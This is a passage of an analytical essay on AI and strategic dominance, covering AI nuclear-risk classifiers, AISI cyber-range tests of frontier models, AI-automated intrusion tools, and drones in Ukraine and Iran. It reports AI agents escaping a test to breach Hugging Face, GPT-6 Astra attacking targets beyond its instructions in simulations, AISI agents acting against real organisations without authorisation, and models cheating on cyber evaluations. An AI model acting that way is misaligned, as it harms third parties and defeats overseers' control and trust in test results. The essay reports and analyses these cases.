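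Those percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were worrying, whereas in real use almost none are. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a classifier that wrongly flagged none of those 80 could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged real users who were only discussing events. A second system, which reviews several conversations together, cleared them. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running.

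Anthropic offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The method cannot protect open-weight models, because anyone can use their published parameters to run them without the developer's controls. Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models that someone could adapt for proliferation.

The arrangement also depends on the company and the government staying on good terms. On 27 February 2026, after a dispute over AI safeguards, the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Claude was available across the Livermore laboratory at the time, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Energy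 Department began reviewing its Anthropic contracts. In September, the company lost its legal challenge to the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). It is unclear whether the joint nuclear testing has continued.

### New proliferators and the great powers

Chemical weapons would do little to change the military balance among the great powers, however many groups acquired them. An attack like Aum Shinrikyo's can terrify a city, but armies have protective equipment, and poison, like disease, would leave a rival's missiles intact. The great powers were also able to make chemical weapons long before AI existed.

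A new nuclear state would matter more. The planners of the Nth Country Experiment wanted a design that would give a small nation "a significant effect" abroad, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). Even a few bombs might do that by making an invasion too dangerous, but they would not let the new nuclear state compel the United States, Russia or China. The United States could not compel Stalin in 1948, when it had 50 bombs and he had none. A new nuclear state would probably have fewer than 50, and each of those three countries could retaliate with hundreds.

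The effects among the great powers would be mostly indirect. If an American ally near China built its own bomb, Chinese planners would have another arsenal to worry about, and Washington might lose some control over how a crisis unfolded. If a hostile state built one, American forces would have to take greater risks to operate near it. More nuclear-armed states would also raise the chances of an accident, a theft or a war between neighbours that drew in the great powers.

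None of this would help a state that hoped to dominate all the others, because each newly armed state would add more warheads for it to find and another government that might fire them.

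## Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and AI cyberattack

A cyberattack uses software to spy on, steal from or disable other people's computers. The attacker needs no uranium plant or stock of dangerous materials. AI's effect is also easier to measure in cyberattacks than in biology or chemistry, because researchers can have different models attack a practice network and record how far each one gets, usually without endangering anybody.

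### A 32-step attack on a practice network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a practice network called "The Last Ones", which imitates a small company with about 20 computers. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected customers, was the first model to finish the attack. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73 percent of AISI's expert-level puzzles, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could solve puzzles at that level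 before April 2025.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the practice network in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, since two equally good models could differ by at least as much as these two versions did about a quarter of the time. Results on a second practice network, "Cooling Tower", are better evidence of improvement. This network includes operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. The April version never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

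An attacker with a 30 percent success rate can improve the odds by trying repeatedly. Ten independent attempts would give a chance of $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent, of at least one success. They would also be cheap, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. On a real network, though, the defender might notice the first failure and fix the weakness before the second attempt.

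The Last Ones has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI also gives the model initial access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain. The designers built in a route to full control, so there is always one to find. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones.

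Cheating and limits on text also make the scores harder to interpret. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers have to check how a model got its result. The tests also limit how much text a model can process, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. An attacker with more money could let it continue.

### How quickly the models are improving

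AISI tracks progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80 percent of the time. If the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months it is

$$H(t) = H_0 \cdot 2^{t/d}$$

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, which would multiply the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Leaving out any single model keeps the revised estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

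The test is now too easy to measure the models' limits. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI therefore cannot say how long a task the model could complete, or whether progress has permanently sped up. The tasks also cover narrow skills in self-contained settings, so a doubling of the time horizon does not mean that an attacker can do twice as much damage.

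Even with these reservations, no published figures for missiles, pathogens or warheads show acceleration this clearly.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which rates dangerous capabilities. The framework's April 2025 version reserved that level for models that could, for example, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. AISI's tests on undefended networks can't show that a model has this ability. However, the rating is OpenAI's own judgement, and a model could meet the definition by defeating several hardened targets, which is far less than disabling a country's armed forces.

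### "Almost all of our classified systems"

Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's intelligence committee, told a banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He said his source was General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command. Rudd has not confirmed the claim in public, and the NSA declined to comment.

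On 23 June an unnamed US official gave a more limited account in the Associated Press article *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. The official said that Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker might use) within hours, in a test Anthropic and the intelligence agencies ran together. This did not mean, the official added, that the model had been able to exploit them in that time. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) also describes an authorised test and no outside breach. According to the Bulgarian news site Dnes.bg, the New York Times also reported that these were controlled evaluations.

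The two versions differ on how much Mythos did and to how many systems. An attacker who finds a flaw still has to exploit it and get past any defenders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reports Warner saying that Mythos penetrated nearly every system it was *tested against*, which could be five systems or five hundred. Nobody has published the list, or said what access the testers gave the model or whether the people running the systems were trying to stop it.

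Quick break-ins also predate Mythos. In 2018 GAO described a two-person test team that got into a US weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. If Mythos found flaws in many classified systems within hours, that would be alarming and perhaps a large increase in scale, but the systems' own weaknesses would partly explain it. IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026) notes that old and custom-built systems are hard to modernise, and recommends isolating them and watching them more closely until their owners can replace them.

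The official's version, in which defenders find flaws in their own networks before attackers do, is believable. Warner's version should not count as evidence that AI can defeat a state's secret networks.

*CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons*, an agency report in The Straits Times, says CIA director John Ratcliffe told an Amazon cloud-computing conference on 30 June that it would be "not misplaced" to call the abilities of frontier models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The report describes his speech as a tacit defence of the administration's controls on powerful models, which the administration had extended to two Anthropic models that month. Ratcliffe therefore had a policy to justify, although he may also have information that the public does not.

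The comparison with nuclear weapons is a reasonable guide to how important AI cyberattacks are, but a poor description of how they work. Unlike a nuclear bomb, a cyberattack requires knowledge of how its target is organised, and installing an update can cancel its effect.

*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that frontier AI could accelerate both cyberattacks and cyber defence. According to Dnes.bg, the alliance expects this change within months, not years. The warning includes no prediction of whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

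### Attacks on real organisations

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's experimental AI agents escaped from a test and got into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human had ordered the attack. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported at the time that Hugging Face had fended it off with considerable effort, partly by using open-weight models. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that California sued OpenAI over the incident in November, accusing it of inadequate safeguards and misleading the public. OpenAI denies the accusations.

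The breach shows that AI agents can harm a technically skilled company outside a practice network. It also shows such a company recovering.

Criminals and spies deliberately use AI for cyberattacks. On 13 November the FBI warned about ARTEX, a free tool that directs AI models through several stages of an intrusion. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing, but according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), attackers have used it since at least August against banks, governments, defence companies and others. Some went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In one campaign against South Korean financial institutions, attackers stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

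The FBI notice first stated that another campaign had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers of a cloud backup service. Six days later, the text in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) said "attempted sign-ins" instead, which does not establish that attackers gained access. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that the notice names no hospital or government department breached with ARTEX. The warning coincided with a run of failures at Microsoft, American banks and the aviation authority, but Stanton (2026), in *What is ARTEX?*, found no evidence linking the failures to the tool.

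Google published its own findings on 16 November in a blog post, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), and a full report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which has the more restrained subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". The main discovery was a system that found flaws in software and attacked them without human involvement. Google's analysts had never seen attackers use such a system before. Its operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

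Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* points out that Google did not claim that any intrusion was autonomous from start to finish. Google also used the occasion to promote an AI defence product. Khaama Press reported that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, said attackers were mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a larger scale rather than inventing methods.

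The figures in NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* broadly fit Hultquist's description. Zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the software's maker has a fix, rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026, then to 22 in August. A single month's jump could be a fluke or the first sign that AI is helping attackers find unknown flaws.

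This evidence supports the uplift claim more strongly than anything in the biological or chemical cases, because the attacks had real victims. But nobody knows how many of these intrusions the same people would have managed without AI, and skilled hackers were stealing bank records long before they had it.

### A lead of four to seven months

Many of the attackers did not need a frontier model. The FBI found that the most common models on attackers' copies of ARTEX were Chinese, mainly cheap ones from DeepSeek. This matters for the claim that one state could dominate, because a leader's advantage depends on rivals lacking similar tools.

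AISI estimates that on cyber tasks, two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. If the length of tasks that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a 4-to-7-month lead means that the leader's models can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's can. That is a useful advantage, but a follower could partly offset it by running more agents or employing more people.

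AISI warns that the estimate may not hold for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because they improved so abruptly. A later test suggests that this caution was justified. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a Chinese model released in July, three months after Mythos Preview. (CAISI is the US government's counterpart to AISI.) Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In a separate test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws into working attacks. The best American models gained full control in about 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none.

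So the American lead may have widened again among the most capable models, but Kimi K3 could occasionally finish an attack that no model had finished before April. The United States held this capability alone for about three months, compared with four years for the atomic bomb. These comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test, and the Chinese government may have better ones or steal them.

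### Stopping a nuclear launch

Mitre's "splendid first cyber strike" would stop an enemy from retaliating with its own cyberattack. A cyberattack would also have to prevent nuclear retaliation to give the attacker a decisive strategic advantage, and the obvious target is nuclear command and control.

That target is attractive because an attacker may have fewer things to disable. In the earlier example, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers had only a 0.6 percent chance of destroying them all. Suppose the rival has five separate ways to send a launch order, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of blocking each. The chance of blocking all five is $0.95^5$, or about 77 percent. If all five share a faulty component, one flaw might disable them all.

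States with nuclear weapons have had decades to worry about losing contact with their forces. The United States can send orders by land line, satellite, several kinds of radio and command aircraft. Each British missile submarine carries a safe containing a sealed letter from the prime minister, with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government. A hacker can't delete the letter, and cutting every link to London might persuade the captain to open it.

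In 2010, a single equipment fault at an air base in Wyoming cut launch crews' normal contact for about an hour with 50 nuclear missiles, a ninth of the country's land-based total. But officials said aircraft could still have launched them, and the fault did not affect the other 400 or the submarines.

Many military systems also have no connection to outside networks. This isolation makes an attack much harder, but not impossible. Stuxnet, malicious software that most researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges at a plant with an isolated control network. An attacker who gets code into such a network may be unable to update it or find out whether it has worked.

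Cyberattacks can reach much of civilian life because banks, ports, hospitals and power companies depend on connected computers. Their reach into a nuclear arsenal is doubtful. Temporarily disabling a rival's command system might help an attacker who was also striking the missiles, but by itself it would leave the warheads intact, and the rival would work to restore contact with its forces.

### Rehearsing against a secret network

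An attacker can practise on a copy of the rival's network only if it knows what to copy. The rival keeps its software, connections and emergency procedures secret and may change them at any time. AI could help fill in a model of the network from stolen documents, but its guesses would be least reliable for the parts the documents leave out. Testing the attack on the real network risks revealing it. An attacker can also spend years gaining hidden access and lose it when a technician replaces an old computer.

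By August 2026, the two most reliable models completed The Last Ones in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The network had no defenders, and its designers had guaranteed that a working route existed. Those rates will probably rise, but a leader planning to disable a nuclear command system would want a better than 99 percent chance of success on the first attempt, against people trying to stop the attack.

AI agents also sometimes do things that nobody asked for. AISI reported in September that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its instructions more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web gave the rate as 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's own agents had already taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine test. A general could tolerate an unplanned action in an attack on a bank's website, but inside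 a network connected to nuclear weapons, it could start a war.

### Patches, old systems and speed

Cyberattack's main strength is speed of fielding, because software has almost no production stage. A state that trains a better model can run thousands of copies as soon as it has enough computers, although its intelligence agencies may need years to get access to the targets.

The defender's main countermeasure is patching, or changing software to remove a flaw. Once a rival has patched a flaw, an attack that depends on it no longer works anywhere the attacker intended to use it. AI also helps with patching. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to technology companies through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had similar models, and the government test was part of the same project. More than 100 security specialists asked the administration to lift its controls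 on Anthropic's models. According to Associated Press, they said that restrictions would weaken American defenders, and they called Mythos "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good".

Those who think attackers have the advantage reply that many systems never get the patch. Hospitals, factories and armed forces run old software that nobody maintains or that they cannot switch off to repair. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, so a defender has to find and fix them all. Announcing a patch also alerts attackers to the flaw, and Google's analysts found AI especially effective against flaws that already have a fix. If an intrusion takes three hours and the owner installs updates once a month, the attacker will usually break in before the owner installs the patch.

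This argument is strong for ordinary organisations, and it could also apply to much of an army's supply system, which depends on private contractors with weak security. A country that used AI to paralyse a rival's transport and electricity at the start of a war might gain much of the advantage that subnuclear dominance is supposed to bring.

It is weaker for nuclear command, where one owner with a large budget looks after a limited number of systems. Old equipment can also be harder to attack. The US Air Force kept floppy disks in part of its nuclear command network until 2019, and few hackers could reach a computer that old from abroad. The defender can also slow the attack by disconnecting machines and sending orders by other means. The attacks seen so far give up stealth to gain speed. The tools Google and the FBI describe generate a lot of traffic that defenders can notice, though Google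 expects them to become quieter as models improve.

### What cyber campaigns have achieved

Past cyberattacks have caused damage but achieved little. Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. In 2025 Israel and the United States resorted to bombing Iran's nuclear sites. In December 2015 Russian hackers cut the power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers. Workers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand, and Ukraine made no concessions. In February 2022 Russia disabled a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, about an hour before the invasion began. The Ukrainians found other ways to communicate and held Kyiv.

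These campaigns took place before models like Mythos existed, and none was an all-out attack on a whole country. AI could make a future campaign much larger and help attackers break systems again as fast as the defender repairs them. A blackout that lasted for months would be a catastrophe far worse than anything these campaigns caused. But to force a surrender, the attacker would have to sustain the damage against a government that could respond with bombs. The attacker would also want to stop the damage from spreading to neutral countries. The Russian malware NotPetya, aimed at Ukraine in 2017, spread around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage, some of it to Russian companies.

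A cyberattack is also hard to use as a threat. A state can parade its missiles without making them less effective, but if it proves that it can enter a rival's command network, the rival will learn where to look and start disconnecting systems. Without proof, the rival may not believe the threat.

A cyberattack on nuclear command could also provoke the launch it was meant to prevent. Officers whose warning screens and telephones failed during a crisis would not know what was coming next, and might conclude that missiles were already on the way. They would then have to decide whether to launch while they still could.

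## Drones in Ukraine and the Iran war

Russia and Ukraine do much of their fighting with drones, and in 2026 Iran used drones and missiles against American forces and their allies. These wars are the best available evidence on whether cheap weapons with some AI on board can decide a conflict. Both sides had drones in each war, so neither shows what one side could achieve if it alone had them.

### Production and casualties in Ukraine

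The most common drone at the Ukrainian front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from its camera. Many carry explosives and crash into the target. FPV drones arrived in 2023, when the army was short of artillery shells, according to a statement by Ukraine's security council reported in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026).

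Ukraine's defence minister said in December 2025 that the armed forces would receive three million FPV drones that year, nearly 2.5 times as many as in 2024 (Zadorozhnyy, *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones*, 2025). TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial* (2026) reports independent estimates that put Ukraine's output at about 4 million aerial and naval drones in 2025 and 5 to 6 million in 2026. Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian output at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year.

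Higher Ukrainian figures are mostly plans or factory capacity. For example, RBC-Ukraine's *Мільйони дронів за рік* (2026) reports a deputy minister's target of more than 7 million drones in 2026. In October the defense ministry said that deliveries through its procurement agency had grown almost 3.7-fold in a year, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with analysts' estimate of 50 percent growth in production, unless the agency now buys drones that other bodies used to buy.

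Drones probably cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. In January 2026, Latvia's security service estimated that drones caused 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries, according to hirado.hu's *Ukrajnai háború* (2026). Ukraine attributed 32,739 of 46,230 Russian losses in September to drones, or about 71 percent. Ukrainian units record each hit on video and a government body checks it, according to Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026). The units earn points, which they can exchange for more equipment.

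The video check makes it harder to invent hits, but the points give units a reason to claim doubtful ones, and footage of an explosion may not show whether the soldier died. Outsiders cannot check the totals. Kyiv Independent's *Why more Russians are reportedly dying in Ukraine than ever before* (2026) calls casualty estimates among the war's most politically sensitive figures and the hardest to confirm. The claim that drones cause most Russian losses is believable, but the exact percentage is unreliable.

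### What onboard guidance adds

Nearly all of these drones still have human pilots. With the most useful AI feature, the pilot finds a target and locks on to it, and a small onboard computer steers the last stretch of the flight even if jamming cuts the radio link.

The best-known figures on the effect of autonomous navigation come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. It reports that the technology raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds independently with probability $p$, an army needs an average of $1/p$ drones per hit, or 6.7 at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. This is close to the study's own estimate that the number of drones needed per target falls from eight or nine to one or two.

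These figures come from interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and officials and with manufacturers, some of whom sell the guidance systems. They do not come from a trial in which similar drones attacked the same targets under the same jamming. The definition of "success" is also fairly loose, since a drone only has to strike within a reasonable radius and may miss a tank's weak point.

The average combines pilots of different skill levels. Highly skilled operators told CSIS that they already succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time, so guidance might roughly double their hit rate while multiplying a beginner's by five. A soldier can learn the autonomous features in a day or less. The biology trial did not find this kind of help for novices, but with drones the computer does the difficult part itself.

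In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of that year's total. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 purchases to have AI guidance. Yet *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) reports that Ukraine also trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Soldiers told Steckler that an FPV pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective. Ukraine would not need to train so many pilots if it could rely on the software.

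### Jamming, fibre and nets

Drones depended on radio when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. The American company Skydio had supplied drones that used fixed frequencies, and Russian jamming soon disrupted them. FPV drones spread in 2023, and armies protected valuable vehicles with portable jammers with a radius of 200 to 300 metres. By March 2025, operators told CSIS that small, cheap FPV drones had a success rate of only 10 to 15 percent on most missions, though pilot error and hills that blocked the signal caused some of the failures.

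Drones controlled through an optical fibre can avoid jamming, because jammers cannot block a signal inside the fibre. In spring 2024 Ukrainian soldiers began finding Russian drones that unrolled a thin fibre behind them, connecting them to the pilot. Russia used these drones heavily against the road that supplied Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region, and most of those troops withdrew in March 2025. Ukraine built its own fibre-optic drones, and one later won the first phase of a Pentagon competition with a score of 99.3 out of 100.

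Armies then turned to physical barriers. In early 2025 Russian troops hung netting over a supply road near Bakhmut, and Ukraine covered many of its own roads that year. Nets work against any drone that has to fly into its target, whether its pilot controls it by radio or fibre-optic cable. But nets tear, and a careful pilot can look for a gap. Fibre-optic drones also have to carry a heavy spool, and their cable can snag.

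Autonomous guidance was the other way to counter jamming, and soldiers responded by trying to fool the drones' cameras. Both armies now use inflatable and plywood decoys, smoke, and cloaks that hide body heat. Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining their models on new images from the front.

Each of these advantages faded within a year or two, although none disappeared completely. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware in weeks, but that encrypted software takes much longer. AI could therefore make a lead last longer than a new airframe would, although the enemy could still use nets to stop the drones.

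Long-range drones have gone through a faster cycle of countermeasures. Ukraine developed cheap interceptor drones to hit Russia's propeller-driven ones, and Russia moved to jet engines. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that about 70 percent of the 96 strike drones in one attack on 28 August 2026 were jet-powered. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Ukraine was shooting down 55 percent of the jet drones by late September, and that President Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on more.

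Countermeasures also become less effective over time. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) reports that Russian guided bombs became much more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming. Researchers attribute the improvement to modernised satellite equipment.

Drone innovation has produced very little movement on the ground. Drones have created a "kill zone" up to 20 kilometres deep, and a Ukrainian military spokesman said in September 2026 that Russia had largely stopped using tanks in assaults. Russia captured 0.6 percent of Ukraine's territory in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025, according to estimates in Antena 3's *Ucraina a ridicat un „zid de drone” împotriva armatei ruse* (2026). The Latvian security service concluded that drones make the fighting more dynamic but reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough.

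### Five thousand targets a day

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. American and Israeli aircraft bombed the country almost at will, and the American military used AI to help choose targets. Its Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources on one screen. An official at the American agency that analyses satellite images said that computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's Claude had raised it to 5,000.

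The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, though some accounts include Israeli strikes in that total. If the official's figure is right, Maven could process targets about fifteen times as fast as the aircraft and missiles hit them. By then targeting was no longer the slow stage, so speeding it up further would have gained little, as Amdahl's law predicts. Ammunition was one of the remaining limits. CFR's *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* reports that the US Army used its entire stock of one new long-range missile.

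Faster targeting did not guarantee good targeting. An airstrike on a school in Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the military opened a formal investigation. It is unclear whether AI played any part in the strike.

The bombing killed Iran's supreme leader and many other officials, but the government replaced them and stayed in power. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, Arquilla (2026) concludes that strategic air power failed again even with AI's help. The failure does not prove that the targeting software was poor, because even with a perfect list of targets, the United States would still have been hoping that the government would give in. In 1949, Harmon's committee doubted that bombing would make the Soviet government do so.

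### Iran's drones and the cost of stopping them

Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region. Its attacks killed seven American service members and destroyed or damaged at least eight aircraft. Missiles, not drones, caused some of the most expensive damage, including the loss of a $300 million E-3 early-warning aircraft.

But they were extremely cheap. Estimates for a Shahed, Iran's main attack drone, range from $7,000 to $35,000. The table compares that cost with the price of one interceptor, using figures from Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security.

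| Interceptor | Cost | Multiple of a $35,000 drone | Multiple of a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

Even at the higher estimate, all 4,400 drones would have cost about $154 million, the price of 38 Patriot missiles. But comparing prices leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is sensible, and the United States can afford to lose more money than Iran can. The shortage of missiles was harder to solve. The United States used roughly half of its Patriots and 50 to 80 percent of its THAAD interceptors, which defend against ballistic missiles. Replacing them will take years.

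The cost gap may not last. Merops, itself a drone, costs less than the weapon it destroys, even at the higher estimate. The Shahed is also easy to copy. A small American company reverse-engineered it and won a $30 million contract in summer 2025, and its version, LUCAS, was used in combat less than a year later.

Iran gained most from its pressure on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil leaves the Gulf. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, credits cheap and accurate drones and missiles with letting Iran close the strait, which raised global energy prices. He also credits Iran's long preparation for an attack and its success in importing goods despite an American blockade. His essay appears in translation in *ایران چگونه قواعد جنگ را تغییر داد؟*, a partisan article in the Iranian newspaper Kayhan. A country without a strait to threaten would have gained less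 from the same drones.

### Scharre's argument about American superiority

Scharre argues in *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, June 2026) that the United States used to win by leading in technologies that few others had, such as stealth aircraft and precision-guided bombs, but that drones and AI will not give it a similar lead. Anyone can buy the parts for a cheap drone, and commercial companies develop AI models that rivals can soon match. Small states and armed groups can therefore hurt a much stronger opponent.

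Like Mitre, Scharre thinks adoption matters more than invention. Britain built the first aircraft carriers but had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War, partly because it had put its air force in charge of naval aviation. Ukraine makes four million drones a year, while the US Army is buying 50,000.

Scharre's account of drones is stronger than his account of AI. He describes the United States and China as essentially at technological parity, with Chinese models only a few months behind, but later British and American tests of Kimi K3 showed a clear American lead in cyberattack. He also recommends restricting China's supply of computer chips because computing power determines how widely an army can use its models, so he evidently thinks two countries with equal models could still be unequal.

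The Iran war supports his claim that superiority achieves less than it used to, but it doesn't show that superiority has disappeared. Iran could not stop the bombing, but the United States still failed to get what it wanted, as it had in Vietnam and Afghanistan against opponents with much simpler weapons.

### The case for swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that share information and divide the work among themselves. Scharre expects swarms of thousands to hunt moving targets, overwhelm defences and keep communications working under attack. One commander could direct hundreds of drones, whereas today almost every drone needs its own pilot.

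Coordination can let an army destroy more targets with fewer drones. Suppose an army sends 200 drones against 100 vehicles, and each drone has a 75 percent chance of destroying its target. If the army assigns two drones to each vehicle in advance, about six vehicles survive on average. If the drones can see which vehicles are already burning and move on to the others, the army needs only about 133 drones on average to destroy all 100. It also avoids leaving survivors, which make a disarming strike so risky.

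The strongest argument for swarms as a decisive weapon combines this efficiency with production on Ukraine's scale. If one side in Ukraine had a million coordinated drones and the other had only piloted ones, the swarm could hunt enemy pilots, guns and supply trucks throughout the kill zone faster than the enemy replaced them. Infantry could then advance through the gap. Interceptors might not help much, because a defence that can stop 50 drones in ten minutes will let 150 through if 200 arrive together. The side with better AI might also adapt faster, because a software update could improve all its drones at once.

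This would be a real change from the present stalemate. Against a country with no nuclear weapons, it might win a war.

### Range, factories and defenders

No army has such a swarm. CSIS found only small experiments in early 2025, and in January 2026 the head of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian drone company, called the state of swarming "overstated". The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* (2026) describes a real achievement from spring 2026, but "unmanned" did not mean that the machines chose and attacked targets by themselves.

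A small drone has little room for a powerful computer. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models perform about 30 percent worse on hardware that a drone can carry than in the laboratory. A bigger computer needs a bigger battery, which reduces either the drone's range or the weight of explosives it can carry. Larger drones can carry better sensors and fly hundreds of kilometres, but an army can afford fewer of them. The drones in a swarm also have to communicate with one another, which gives the enemy another link to jam. If they lose contact, they return to the fixed assignments used in the calculation above.

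A swarm would be hard to supply and operate. Soldiers have to transport, charge and launch the drones, and in Ukraine the catapults that launch larger ones break after about twenty uses. Friendly jammers already interfere with Ukrainian drones, and adding thousands more drones would make the airspace harder to manage.

The United States may have the best AI for a swarm, but it lacks the factories to build one. The Pentagon plans to have 340,000 cheap drones by 2027, fewer than Ukraine makes in two months. One manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive" because American rules restrict Chinese components in weapons. Ukraine still depends on some of those components. China makes most of the parts, so on current evidence it is better placed than the United States to produce a giant swarm, despite the American lead of a few months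 in AI models.

Defenders can automate as well. The Ukrainian system Zvook uses microphones to detect drones up to 4.8 kilometres away, and each station costs about $500. Cheap sensors like these could direct a swarm of interceptors. The Economist's *The dangerous delusion of modern warfare* discusses whether new technology is making the defender's job easier, since better sensors expose any army that leaves cover to advance. In both wars the attacker expected an easy victory and did not get one, but two wars are too few to settle the question.

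### How drones score

Against a nuclear power, the clearest shortcoming of drones is coverage, because they cannot reach submarines hidden at sea or break open a missile silo with the small charges they carry. They can still stop an army, sink ships in port and burn refineries, and they might one day help to hunt mobile launchers.

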